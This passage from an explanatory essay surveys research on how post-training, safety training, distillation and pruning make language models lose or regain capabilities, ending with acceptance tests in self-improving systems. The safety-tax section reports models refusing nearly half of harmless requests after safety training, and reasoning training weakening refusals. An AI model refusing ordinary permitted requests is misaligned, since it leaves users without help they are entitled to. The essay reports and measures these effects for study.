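$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),$$

the share of lucky answers before the update times the share of wrong answers after it. Harmon and colleagues subtract this from the observed forgetting, and set the result to zero if it comes out negative. The deduction for 0→1 transitions works out to the same number. In the example it is 0.067 × 0.18, or about 1.2 points, which leaves 6.8 points of forgetting and 8.8 of backward transfer.

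The correction is probably too small. It treats questions the model guessed right as no more likely to be answered wrong later than any others, although the model doesn't know the answers to them. Suppose a model scores 80% and then learns and forgets nothing, but guesses afresh the second time. Lucky guesses account for 6.7 points of its first score, and three quarters of them, or 5 points, will be wrong the second time. The formula deducts only 1.3 points, which leaves nearly 4 points of apparent forgetting where there was none. Real models seem to repeat many of their guesses, so the error is smaller in practice. INTELLECT-2, a model that Harmon and colleagues think its training barely changed, shows 1.3 points of forgetting and 1.4 of backward transfer, so a loss of a point or two on this measure means very little.

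### Which knowledge suffers

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public tests that covered about 100 subjects. The models had up to 32 billion weights and came mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The training included further pre-training on code or mathematics, instruction tuning, and training on worked-out reasoning. The results for two models built on the same eight-billion-weight Llama base model are reasonably representative. Meta made one by instruction tuning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the other by training the base model on reasoning generated by its larger model, R1.

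| Kind of question | Instruction tuning: lost | gained | Reasoning training: lost | gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 6.9 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 12.6 |
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 29.0 | 2.8 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 | 4.8 | 28.9 |
| General knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Language | 10.4 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 10.3 |
| Mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.3 | 35.0 |
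| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| All | 10.8 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 15.4 |

(The figures are percentages of all questions in each group, after the correction for guessing.)

After instruction tuning, about a tenth of the model's answers went from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right, so the overall score rose by only 0.6 points. The model gained most in mathematics and logic and lost most on culture and general knowledge. Other models in the study show much the same pattern.

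The large losses on "culture" are uncertain because the group contains just two tests, one on whether statements about sport are plausible and one on recommending films. The "general knowledge" group includes a test of counting objects. The gains are uncertain too, because Harmon and colleagues gave base models and tuned models different prompts. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions that supplies much of the mathematics and science material, the base models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Some of the improvement must come from letting the tuned models reason before answering.

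Reasoning training on small datasets did little damage to instruction-tuned models, which lost between 2.6 and 7.7 points overall. Large datasets gave very mixed results. OpenMath2, a specialist mathematics model, lost 28.8 points out of a possible 54.5. On the mathematics questions it lost 17.1 points and gained only 6.9, which suggests that the scores don't measure mathematical ability alone. Harmon and colleagues read the answers of specialised coding models and found some written inside computer code and others given as a number where the test required a letter. A model may well lose points this way on questions it still knows the answers to.

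Harmon and colleagues found that model merging, which averages the weights of the old and new versions, is an unreliable remedy for these regressions. When they merged one model with the version it was trained from, the result repeated words and phrases, typically without ever giving an answer. They note that they merged only two models, while earlier successes often involved eight or more.

### Changes that accuracy tests miss

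A model can also get worse without losing knowledge. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) sorts model behaviour into three groups. "Can" covers what a model is able to do with ideal prompting, "will" covers what it does by default, such as how long its answers are and whether it refuses, and "how" covers whether it carries out instructions reliably, for example by using tools correctly or remembering a commitment made earlier in a conversation. The paper measures these with 28 existing tests, some of them adapted, and reports each result as a percentage change from the model's score before training, so a fall from 80 to 72 counts as −10%.

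They trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical material. The two main methods were instruction tuning on 60,000 examples and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. A Qwen model with 80 billion weights shows why they wanted a broader test. After training on legal data, it scored 0.4% higher on a hard exam of general knowledge and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

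Instruction tuning caused the larger losses almost everywhere:

| What changed after legal instruction tuning | Largest reported fall | Model family |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in other languages | 29.4% | Llama |
| Willingness to attempt an underspecified task | 54.9% | Gemma |
| Length and detail of answers | 39.3% | Gemma |
| Consistency over several turns of conversation | 16.6% | Llama |
| Following instructions | 13.5% | Llama |
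| Knowledge and skills, including mathematics and code | 11.3% | Gemma |

In a comparison under matched training conditions, the average loss was 12.66% for instruction tuning and 2.71% for DPO. Applying DPO after instruction tuning also restored some abilities. Llama's loss in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and the share of relevant points its answers covered rose from 14.1% below the original model's to 4.8% above it. The quick recovery suggests that instruction tuning hadn't destroyed much of either ability.

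Thede and colleagues define forgetting as any systematic change that makes the model worse for its users. This is reasonable for a company choosing a model, but it includes changes that aren't losses of capability. For example, a model that writes shorter answers can usually write long ones on request. The fall in other languages is better evidence of a real loss because it is a fall in accuracy, although the tests don't show how much brief retraining would restore. Thede and colleagues also used one training configuration for all seven models. Joshi and colleagues' experiments with learning rates suggest that gentler settings might have avoided part of the damage from instruction tuning.

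Training on general instructions instead of legal ones did not reliably help. Merging and training only a small set of added weights both reduced the losses, but they also reduced what the model learned about law.

### Had GPT-4 become worse?

In 2023 there was a public argument over whether GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had lost capability or only changed its behaviour. Many ChatGPT users believed it had deteriorated since its release in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions and found large differences. They asked each version to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

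The June version answered "composite" almost every time, and a model that always does so scores 50% on that test. It had also stopped showing its work. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, working out the square root and trying the possible divisors one by one, while the June version wrote about four, the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues left out the request to think step by step, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its advantage came from working through the steps.

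Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that the first version of the study had used only primes, which made the change look far more dramatic. They also tested composite numbers and concluded that the March version had mostly been guessing "prime", while the June version guessed "composite". They argued that OpenAI's updates had changed the model's behaviour and that the researchers had mistaken this for a loss of capability. They objected to the programming results for a similar reason. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted such answers as failures because a computer could not run them as they stood.

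The balanced test in the revised study addresses part of this criticism. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on it, but the March version scored 84%. Chen and colleagues also read eight of the March version's answers in full and found that the reasoning was mostly sound and seven conclusions were right. So the March version had some skill at the task. But Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still holds, because the June version may have kept the skill and stopped using it. On a second task, counting the numbers with a certain arithmetical property in a short range, accuracy also fell, from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the average answer shrank from 2,164 characters to 10.

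GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved at identifying primes between March and June, from 49.6% to 76.2% accuracy. In March it tended to answer "No" before working through the problem, and sometimes its working then reached the correct answer. By June it did the working first, so some of the improvement apparently came from an ability it already had.

A customer's software that depended on the model stopped working whether the model had lost a capability or only changed its default behaviour. The difference matters for the ratchet because a change in default behaviour is usually easy to reverse.

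### From the alignment tax to the safety tax

Developers also train models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and this training can make them worse at other tasks. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of it to work by Amanda Askell and others in 2021. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI made it by training GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rank answers and a second model learns to predict their rankings and supplies the reward. InstructGPT followed instructions much better than GPT-3 but did worse on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI removed much of the loss with a form of replay, mixing updates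 on the original pre-training text into the reinforcement learning.

The problem returned in a more severe form with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain gives long reasoning before each answer. They then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which it gave a harmful answer.

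| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| Or trained on SafeChain instead | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training had greatly weakened the model's refusals. DirectRefusal restored them but erased all the model's gains in reasoning, leaving it worse at reasoning than the Qwen model it came from. One of the three tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by more than three points. But accuracy also fell on the much larger MATH500 test, from 91.6% to 48.8%.

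Training on SafeChain reduced accuracy less, but it also improved safety less. With a third model, LIMO, it lowered accuracy on science questions from 49.49% to 41.41% while the share of harmful answers stayed at about 30%, so safety training can make a model less accurate without making it safer. With a model that DeepSeek had trained, accuracy fell by only one percentage point. Another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, and Huang and colleagues suspected that training examples do less damage when they resemble what the model being trained would have written itself.

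Xie and colleagues tested this idea by having s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training it on them. When a rewrite rambled on without ending or commented on the instructions, they used the original text instead.

| Safety dataset | Accuracy with the original examples (%) | Accuracy with rewritten examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 |
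| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 |

The untrained model scored 57.8%, so rewriting recovered much of the loss with two of the datasets but only a little with STAR-1. Safety scores stayed about the same, except with DirectRefusal, where they fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. The recovery agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a model forgets less when it is trained on answers close to its existing behaviour. Xie and colleagues also report that ten examples were enough to activate effective refusals. The model seems to have been able to distinguish harmful requests already, and lighter training might have been enough.

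A different remedy works directly on the training steps. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, compute one gradient for safety, $g_s$, and another for reasoning, $g_r$. If the dot product of the two is negative, they replace the safety gradient with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r,$$

which removes the part that works against reasoning. If $g_r = (1,0)$ and $g_s = (-1,2)$, for instance, the corrected gradient is $(0,2)$. Safety training continues along the second weight and leaves the first alone. They also train on reasoning problems alongside the safety examples.

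Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, and their averages nearly support this claim. In a model with seven billion weights, the average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80, while the average over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.50 to 64.82. But the score on one of those five, the programming test LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.76 to 33.73. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only the first-order effect of each training step, not the curvature term. When they removed the gradient correction but kept the mixed data, the two general scores they report fell by only 1 to 2.5 points, so much of the protection came from continuing to train on reasoning throughout.

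The training also made the model refuse too often. Its refusal rate on harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones rose from 4.67% to 47.67%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced the rate to 22.33%, still nearly five times the original.

### Regressions in released models

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that two reasoning models released in April 2025 hallucinated more often than the earlier o1. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 made up answers 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, and so gave more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Its accuracy was 59%, against 47% for o1. o3 therefore declined to answer less often, but had not lost knowledge. o4-mini got only 36% right, which OpenAI attributed to its size, since smaller models know less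 about the world. It is also not really a successor to o1.

OpenAI reduced the problem in the next generation. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, had a factual error rate 65% lower than o3's on questions like those ChatGPT users ask. But the models could search the web in that comparison, so it doesn't show that the PersonQA score recovered.

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had got GPT-5.2's writing quality wrong. Users had complained that it wrote less well than GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. Altman said that OpenAI had concentrated its limited effort on reasoning and coding, and that later versions should write better. His remark is useful evidence of how a developer chooses what to neglect, but weak evidence of a lost capability, because writing quality is partly a matter of taste and he gave no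 score to compare later versions against.

The open OpenThinker models allow a more exact comparison between versions. Harmon and colleagues tested OpenThinker-7B and the later OpenThinker3-7B against the same starting model, an instruction-tuned Qwen. The first version lost 12.6 points and gained 7.7, so reasoning training made it worse overall. OpenThinker3 lost 8.4 and gained 9.7. Losses on common-sense questions fell from 18.1 points to 9.5, although losses on language questions rose from 10.7 to 12.7. OpenThinker3 was trained from the original Qwen model, which could still answer the questions that the first version had started getting wrong, so nobody had to reteach the first version those answers.

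### What developers let slip and what they repair

Developers tend to repair failures that show up in a prominent test or in customers' complaints, such as factual errors in GPT-5. Safety-training researchers test mathematics and coding before and after the training, and have reduced the losses from 30 points or more to about one on average. Instruction-following also recovers easily, because most later rounds of post-training reward it.

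Models get worse at things that few developers check after a narrow round of training: working in other languages, recalling scattered facts about sport and film, staying consistent in long conversations, and prose style. Some of these losses are deliberate compromises. A law firm that wants short, uniform answers in English may be happy with a model that Thede and colleagues would count as having forgotten something. Other losses probably go unnoticed, since a decline in Swahili doesn't show up in an English test.

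This pattern gives little reason to expect dangerous capabilities to fade by accident. Harmon and colleagues' science and technology group includes exam questions on virology, chemistry and computer security. After instruction tuning, Llama lost 5.9 points in this group and gained 15.1. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, lost 2.2 and gained 13.8. Exam questions are very different from instructions for a weapon, and part of the gain came from better prompting. But a dangerous capability would draw on general reasoning, science and programming, which are also what developers most want to sell, so ordinary post-training is less likely to weaken these than most other abilities.

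## Distillation and specialisation: models built to do less

Post-training mostly weakens skills that developers aren't watching, but developers sometimes deliberately build a model that does less, because a model with one job can be much smaller and cheaper to run. The usual method is distillation, in which one model, the student, is trained to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may come close to the teacher at the chosen job but fail at almost everything else, which may be fine with its developer.

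### How a student learns from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation and gave it its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others. They pointed out that a company can use a lot of computation to train a model once, but afterwards has to answer each user quickly and with little computation. It therefore makes sense to train a large model and transfer what it has learned to a small one.

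The teacher supplies more than right answers. Given a picture of a BMW, a good image classifier assigns a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and these numbers carry information about which things resemble each other. The classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

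The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose the scores for car, truck and carrot are 8, 4 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, so a student trained on them learns little beyond "car". At $T=4$ they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the ranking of the wrong answers noticeably affects training.

The developer runs the teacher on a collection of prompts and records its softened probabilities, then runs the student on the same prompts at the same temperature. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

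$$L = (1-w)\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + w\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big), \qquad H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i,$$

where $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the probabilities of teacher and student at temperature $T$, and $y$ is the correct answer, if somebody knows it. The cross-entropy $H$ is small when the student puts its probability where the teacher does. Softening shrinks the gradients by a factor of about $T^2$, so the first term needs that factor to keep its influence. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small $w$. On images of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training but only 74 after learning to match a larger network, which itself made 67.

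A language model produces a probability distribution for every token it writes, so distillation compares teacher and student token by token. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, use the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over the $n$ tokens of an answer:

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, q_k).$$

This differs from the cross-entropy only by an amount that depends on the teacher alone, so minimising one minimises the other.

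A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can train the student on the teacher's written answers instead. In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) could see some of the probabilities. OpenAI's service gave them those of the five most likely tokens at each step, and they set the rest to zero. Training on these probabilities converged faster than training on written answers, but final accuracy was about the same.

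### How far the choice of prompts decides what passes over

The loss counts only errors on the chosen prompts. If no prompt exercises a skill, training does not push a new student to learn it, and a student that already has it may forget it. A developer who wants a narrow model therefore mostly needs to choose narrow prompts.

This control is imperfect, however. Hinton and colleagues left every image of a 3 out of the student's training, and at first the student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Nearly all of these errors came from a single parameter, the student's bias term for the answer "3", which was too low. After the researchers raised it, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly without having seen one in training. The probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits had presumably conveyed what a 3 looks like, for instance by giving some 2s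 a higher probability of being a 3. A student trained only on 7s and 8s still classified 86.8% of all digits correctly after a similar correction.

Skills also transfer unevenly from teacher to student when the prompts are broad. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* describes this in mid-training, the stage between pre-training and post-training. Its proposed remedy gives 1.6 to 1.7 times the reasoning performance of ordinary next-word training while keeping about 97% of the factual recall. The prompts are therefore only a rough guide to what the student can do.

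### Why a small student gives up breadth

Fu and colleagues proposed that a large model has enough capacity for many tasks, while a small one has to concentrate its capacity on fewer. They trained FlanT5, a family of instruction-tuned models from Google, on solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The teacher, a GPT-3.5 model, generated 40 solutions to each of some 7,000 problems, and the researchers kept the roughly 130,000 solutions with correct answers. They measured general ability with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 26 difficult and varied tasks, prompting the models for step-by-step reasoning in one test and for the answer alone in another.

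| Weights in the student | Mathematics (%) | General tasks, step by step (%) | General tasks, answer only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0 → 13.4 | 25.9 → 0.1 | 24.2 → 3.1 |
| 760 million | 6.9 → 20.2 | 30.9 → 0.3 | 30.3 → 6.5 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 35.8 → 0.0 | 39.9 → 3.2 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 41.8 → 0.0 | 47.4 → 19.6 |

The largest student averaged 40.8% over four mathematics tests, compared with 35.9% for LaMDA, a general Google model more than ten times its size. In exchange, the student lost all of its measured ability to reason step by step on other subjects.

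Limited capacity may not be the whole explanation. The step-by-step score had already fallen to zero after about the first 10,000 training examples, while most of the improvement in mathematics came later. If the student were losing one skill as it gained the other, the step-by-step score should have fallen as the mathematics score rose. A score of zero is also suspicious because many of the general tasks are multiple-choice, and a model that guessed would get some of them right. The drop looks more like the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found. Fu and colleagues didn't retrain their students on general tasks, so their results can't settle this.

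Ghita and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a more recent and better controlled experiment. Their teacher was Qwen3-32B, and the task was to sort financial headlines into 35 categories, such as "litigation event" or "credit rating action". They made the student by pruning, which means cutting neurons and whole layers out of a trained network. After each of four rounds of pruning, they distilled the original teacher into the remaining network, using only financial headlines. They measured performance on the task with macro F1, which accounts for both missed headlines and false alarms, averages over the categories, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, on which guessing scores about 25%.

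| Size relative to the teacher | Headline sorting (macro F1) | General knowledge (MMLU, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (teacher) | 1 by definition | 83.6 |
| 79% | 0.772 | 76.5 |
| 58% | 0.753 | 62.1 |
| 37% | 0.623 | 40.9 |
| 16% | 0.776 | 26.9 |

The smallest student sorted headlines as well as one five times its size, but its general knowledge had dropped nearly to chance. The dip at 37% came from unstable training, and results there varied a lot between runs. The headlines were synthetic and the teacher's own labels counted as correct, so the F1 scores measure how closely the student matches the teacher, which may differ from how well it sorts headlines. The experiment also covers only one teacher and one short task.

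As a control, Ghita and colleagues gave the full-size model the same finance training, and its MMLU score stayed at about 82. Narrow training alone did very little harm, and nearly all of the loss came with the reduction in size. This result supports the capacity explanation more strongly than the mathematics experiment does.

Some of the missing knowledge was still recoverable at half size. Pruning to 50% cut the MMLU score to 40.3 before any distillation. Training on the teacher's written reasoning about headlines then raised the score, although that reasoning was not meant to teach law or biology. Full training on category labels alone instead lowered it below 40.3. At 16% of the original size, every method left the score near chance. Nobody tried general training on this smallest student, so the knowledge may still be recoverable, but Ghita and colleagues cite earlier work in which heavy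 compression did damage that further training could not repair.

Specialised models that keep their full size usually lose less capability, and their losses vary more from task to task. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) compares ways of specialising two models with about eight billion weights each. One method, LoRAMoE, freezes the original weights and trains small added modules. It raised the average score on ten general tasks but made the Llama model worse on five of them and the Qwen model worse on three.

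### The economic case for a narrow model

The smallest student in NVIDIA's experiment has 5.24 billion weights, while the teacher has 32.76 billion. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so the student needs about a sixth as much computation per token. At two bytes per weight, the teacher fills about 66 gigabytes of memory and the student about 10.5. The teacher therefore needs a data-centre chip or several smaller ones, while the student fits on a good laptop. Storing each weight in four bits would shrink the student to about 2.6 gigabytes, which many phones can hold. These are rough estimates, and the price of a query also depends on how long the answers are and how busy the machine is. But a bank that sorts millions of headlines a day, and wants each result before the market moves, has good reason to prefer the smaller model.

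Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes that smaller models with stronger training often outperform larger generalists in their own domain. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) gives the example of a 1.5-billion-weight student that had a 671-billion-weight teacher and could look up relevant documents. The student performed about as well as a 32-billion-weight model that had no reasoning training, especially at condition prediction.

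This bears directly on the ratchet argument's premise that no pressure favours a less capable variant. When Ghita and colleagues search for the best way to narrow a network's layers, they solve

$$w^{*} = \underset{w}{\operatorname{argmin}}\,\big[L(w) + \lambda\,\mathrm{size}(w)\big],$$

where $w$ is a possible design, $L(w)$ its loss on test data, and $\lambda$ the weight they give to size. If two designs do the job equally well, the smaller one wins for any positive $\lambda$. Breadth that doesn't help with the job takes up room, so this measure of fitness tends to select against it. Nobody has to dislike the extra capabilities for this to happen. It's enough that they cost money.

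### Skills that need broader training

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows that training a narrow model directly, on data for its one job, sometimes fails. When it works, the developer does not need a general model. In the paper's artificial problem, a network reads 64 random bits and has to report whether certain positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. Each of four simple tasks uses four positions, and a fifth, composite task uses all 16 of those positions together. Extra control bits at the front tell the network which task to do.

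Twenty-seven of the 40 networks trained on all five tasks learned the composite one, typically within 200 million examples. None of another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone had learned it after two billion examples.

The reason is that a network tracking 15 of the 16 positions in an odd-or-even problem does no better than chance, since the last bit flips the answer half the time. Training therefore has no gradual path to follow. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the simple tasks can avoid the larger search by combining four results it can already compute. Michaud and colleagues think that the networks do this in stages, with the first layer working out the four simple answers and the second combining them. Consistent with this, networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite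 task less often and much more slowly, even when they had as many weights.

They describe the problem as fairly contrived, and note that a self-driving car doesn't have to learn from a large body of text first. It's unclear how many valuable skills resemble the composite task. Advanced programming might, since it draws on language, logic and knowledge of the program's subject. For skills like this, the practical way to get a strong narrow model is for somebody to build a broad one first.

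### Cutting a network down

A developer who tries to make a narrow model by deleting the neurons one skill doesn't need may leave parts of other skills behind, because skills can share neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two unrelated composite tasks. They scored each neuron by how much removing it changed the loss on the first task, then deleted neurons from least to most important for as long as brief retraining could restore 98% accuracy on that task. In many of the networks, brief retraining also restored some of the second task. The retraining was too short to teach either task from scratch, so parts of the mechanism for the second task must have survived among the neurons used for the first. How much survived varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and in some the second task was gone.

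A different kind of training separated the two tasks more reliably. Michaud and colleagues continued training on the first task while adding a penalty called the group lasso:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^2},$$

where each group $g$ contains the weights going into and out of one neuron. Squaring every weight without the square root would make small weights almost free, and many neurons would survive with a faint influence. With the square root, the pressure on a neuron stays constant as its weights shrink, so a neuron that doesn't earn its place goes to zero. In the network they show, they could then delete more neurons than before, and the second task did not come back at any level of pruning.

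They also compared pruning with distillation as ways of making small specialists. For recognising even digits, pruned networks reached 97% accuracy with fewer neurons and less data than distilled ones, and only pruned networks did so consistently with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. For predicting the next token in Python code, pruning and retraining a one-billion-weight Llama model needed much less data than distilling an eight-billion-weight Llama into a new student. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the pruned model started from pre-trained weights and the distilled student from random ones. It is still useful for deciding how to make a specialist when a general model is already available.

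Most surprisingly, it hardly mattered which neurons they removed. Choosing neurons by their importance for Python gave a better model at first, but after moderate retraining, a model with randomly chosen cuts did just as well. If the network had contained a block of "Python neurons", random cuts should have done lasting damage. The skill seems to have been spread widely enough for retraining to rebuild it from whatever remained.

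Pruning is an unreliable way to remove a particular capability because skills are spread across neurons, and an unwanted skill can survive in neurons that also serve others. Michaud and colleagues did not test their digit and Python models outside their narrow tasks, so nobody knows how narrow those models were. Distillation into a new student model avoids part of the problem because the student's weights never held the unwanted skill. Some researchers therefore use it to make deliberate unlearning more durable.

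### How cheaply breadth comes back

Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, measured what it takes to restore a specialist's general skills. They trained a Qwen model with four billion weights to play fictional characters, and its average over nine general tests fell from 53.4 to 30.9. They then had the specialist answer 10,000 general prompts drawn from public data, with the original model as its teacher. For each token $y_t$ that the specialist wrote after the text $h_t$, the training signal was

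$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{original}}(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t \mid h_t)},$$

which is positive if the original model would have been more likely to write that token. Another 10,000 role-play prompts, with the specialist's earlier version as teacher, protected the new skill.

| | Original model | Specialist | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play: general average | 53.4 | 30.9 | 49.1 |
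| Role-play: logic puzzles | 79.5 | 31.5 | 76.3 |
| Role-play: creative writing | 65.8 | 4.2 | 33.3 |
| Medicine: general average | 53.4 | 41.0 | 45.8 |
| Medicine: following instructions | 84.7 | 49.0 | 59.9 |

The role-play model regained about four fifths of what it had lost, and its role-play score also rose. The medical specialist, an eight-billion-weight model trained by another group, regained only about two fifths. General and specialist training pulled the weights in opposing directions most of the time, so the researchers alternated between them, taking three recovery steps for every step that protected the specialism.

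Twenty thousand prompts is tiny compared with the pre-training of any modern model, and 10,000 general prompts could hardly have taught logic puzzles to a model with no grounding in them. Most of the role-play model's lost ability was therefore probably latent, though a comparison with a model that had never had these skills would have made this more certain. Both specialists were also as large as the models they came from, so they had plenty of room for the old skills. A student cut to 16% of its teacher's size has much less room, and a developer might have to add weights back before retraining could restore the lost skills.

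The method also needs the original general model as a teacher. A thief who had that model would already have the missing capabilities, and would gain little by restoring the specialist this way. A thief with only the specialist would have to find another teacher or other data, and these experiments don't measure how hard that would be.

### When the loss would reach the lineage

A distilled or pruned student is built from its teacher but can't do many things its teacher could, so it refutes the strict version of the ratchet for that step. The finance student is a convincing example because its general knowledge stayed near the guessing level under every method tried. Developers make such models deliberately and under predictable conditions, when the model's size is limited, its job is narrow and the buyer cares about cost. This regularity is also evidence against the weak version, at least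 for derived models.

But the teacher usually still exists, and developers normally build the next general model from the teacher or from a new pre-training run. Later models would inherit the specialist's loss only if developers built them from the specialist, without broad data or a broad teacher that could restore the missing capabilities.

A model's narrowness can pass to models distilled from it. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), researchers trained chemistry specialists from a 14-billion-weight Qwen model and then distilled each specialist into a further model. Full retraining damaged the specialist's performance outside chemistry, and the model distilled from it did even worse there, scoring 3.46. A different tuning method raised the specialist's chemistry score from 23.80 to 35.76 while keeping its other skills, and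 the model distilled from it kept them too. The distilled models ranked in the same order as the specialists they came from.

Large developers mostly do the reverse and combine specialists into a general model. According to course slides by Lambert and Timbers, NVIDIA distilled more than ten teachers, for subjects such as code and mathematics, into Nemotron 3 Ultra, and repeated the process with updated teachers. MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from June 2026, combines three specialists in a similar way. Chen, Ou and colleagues report that the makers of GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 use distillation between training stages to combine capabilities or recover ones that have degraded. In these lineages each specialist is a side branch, and the capabilities it lost are still available from the others.

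A company that makes only specialist models may not be able to keep them narrow for long either. *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes using an openly available general model as the second teacher, so the company wouldn't need broad data of its own. The company would have a reason to do this whenever customers wanted a specialist that could also hold an ordinary conversation.

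Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a general model's intelligence is largely a collection of separate skills or comes from a single method that works across subjects. How far specialised models could replace general ones depends on the answer. If the skills are separate, developers should be able to transfer the ones they want into strong narrow models, and might eventually have little reason to maintain the general model. If there is a single method, a narrow model as strong as the best general ones may be very hard to build. Developers who want the best performance would then keep training broad models, with whatever dangerous capabilities come with the breadth.

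## Loss of earlier skills in systems that improve themselves

When a developer combines specialist models into a general one, its engineers can check which skills are missing and restore them. A system that improves itself relies on an automatic test instead, so the skills it keeps depend heavily on what that test measures.

### The acceptance test

A self-improving system works in a loop, which *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides into four stages: the system diagnoses a weakness, proposes changes, evaluates them, and applies the accepted ones. The next round starts from the changed system. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine edits an agent's code and keeps the variants that improve its benchmark performance (*GDPevo*, 2026).

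Whether such a loop works as a ratchet depends on its acceptance test. PowerPlay, the early scheme that preserves its old solutions, has the strictest one. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a program that invents its own tasks and modifies itself to solve them. Suppose the current version, $s_{i-1}$, solves the recorded tasks $T_1, \dots, T_{i-1}$. A search then looks for a new task $T_i$ and a modified version $s_i$, and accepts the pair only if

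$$s_{i-1} \text{ fails } T_i \quad\text{and}\quad s_i \text{ solves every one of } T_1, \dots, T_i.$$

The strict ratchet holds for the tasks on the list because the test accepts only versions that solve all of them, however the search generates proposals.

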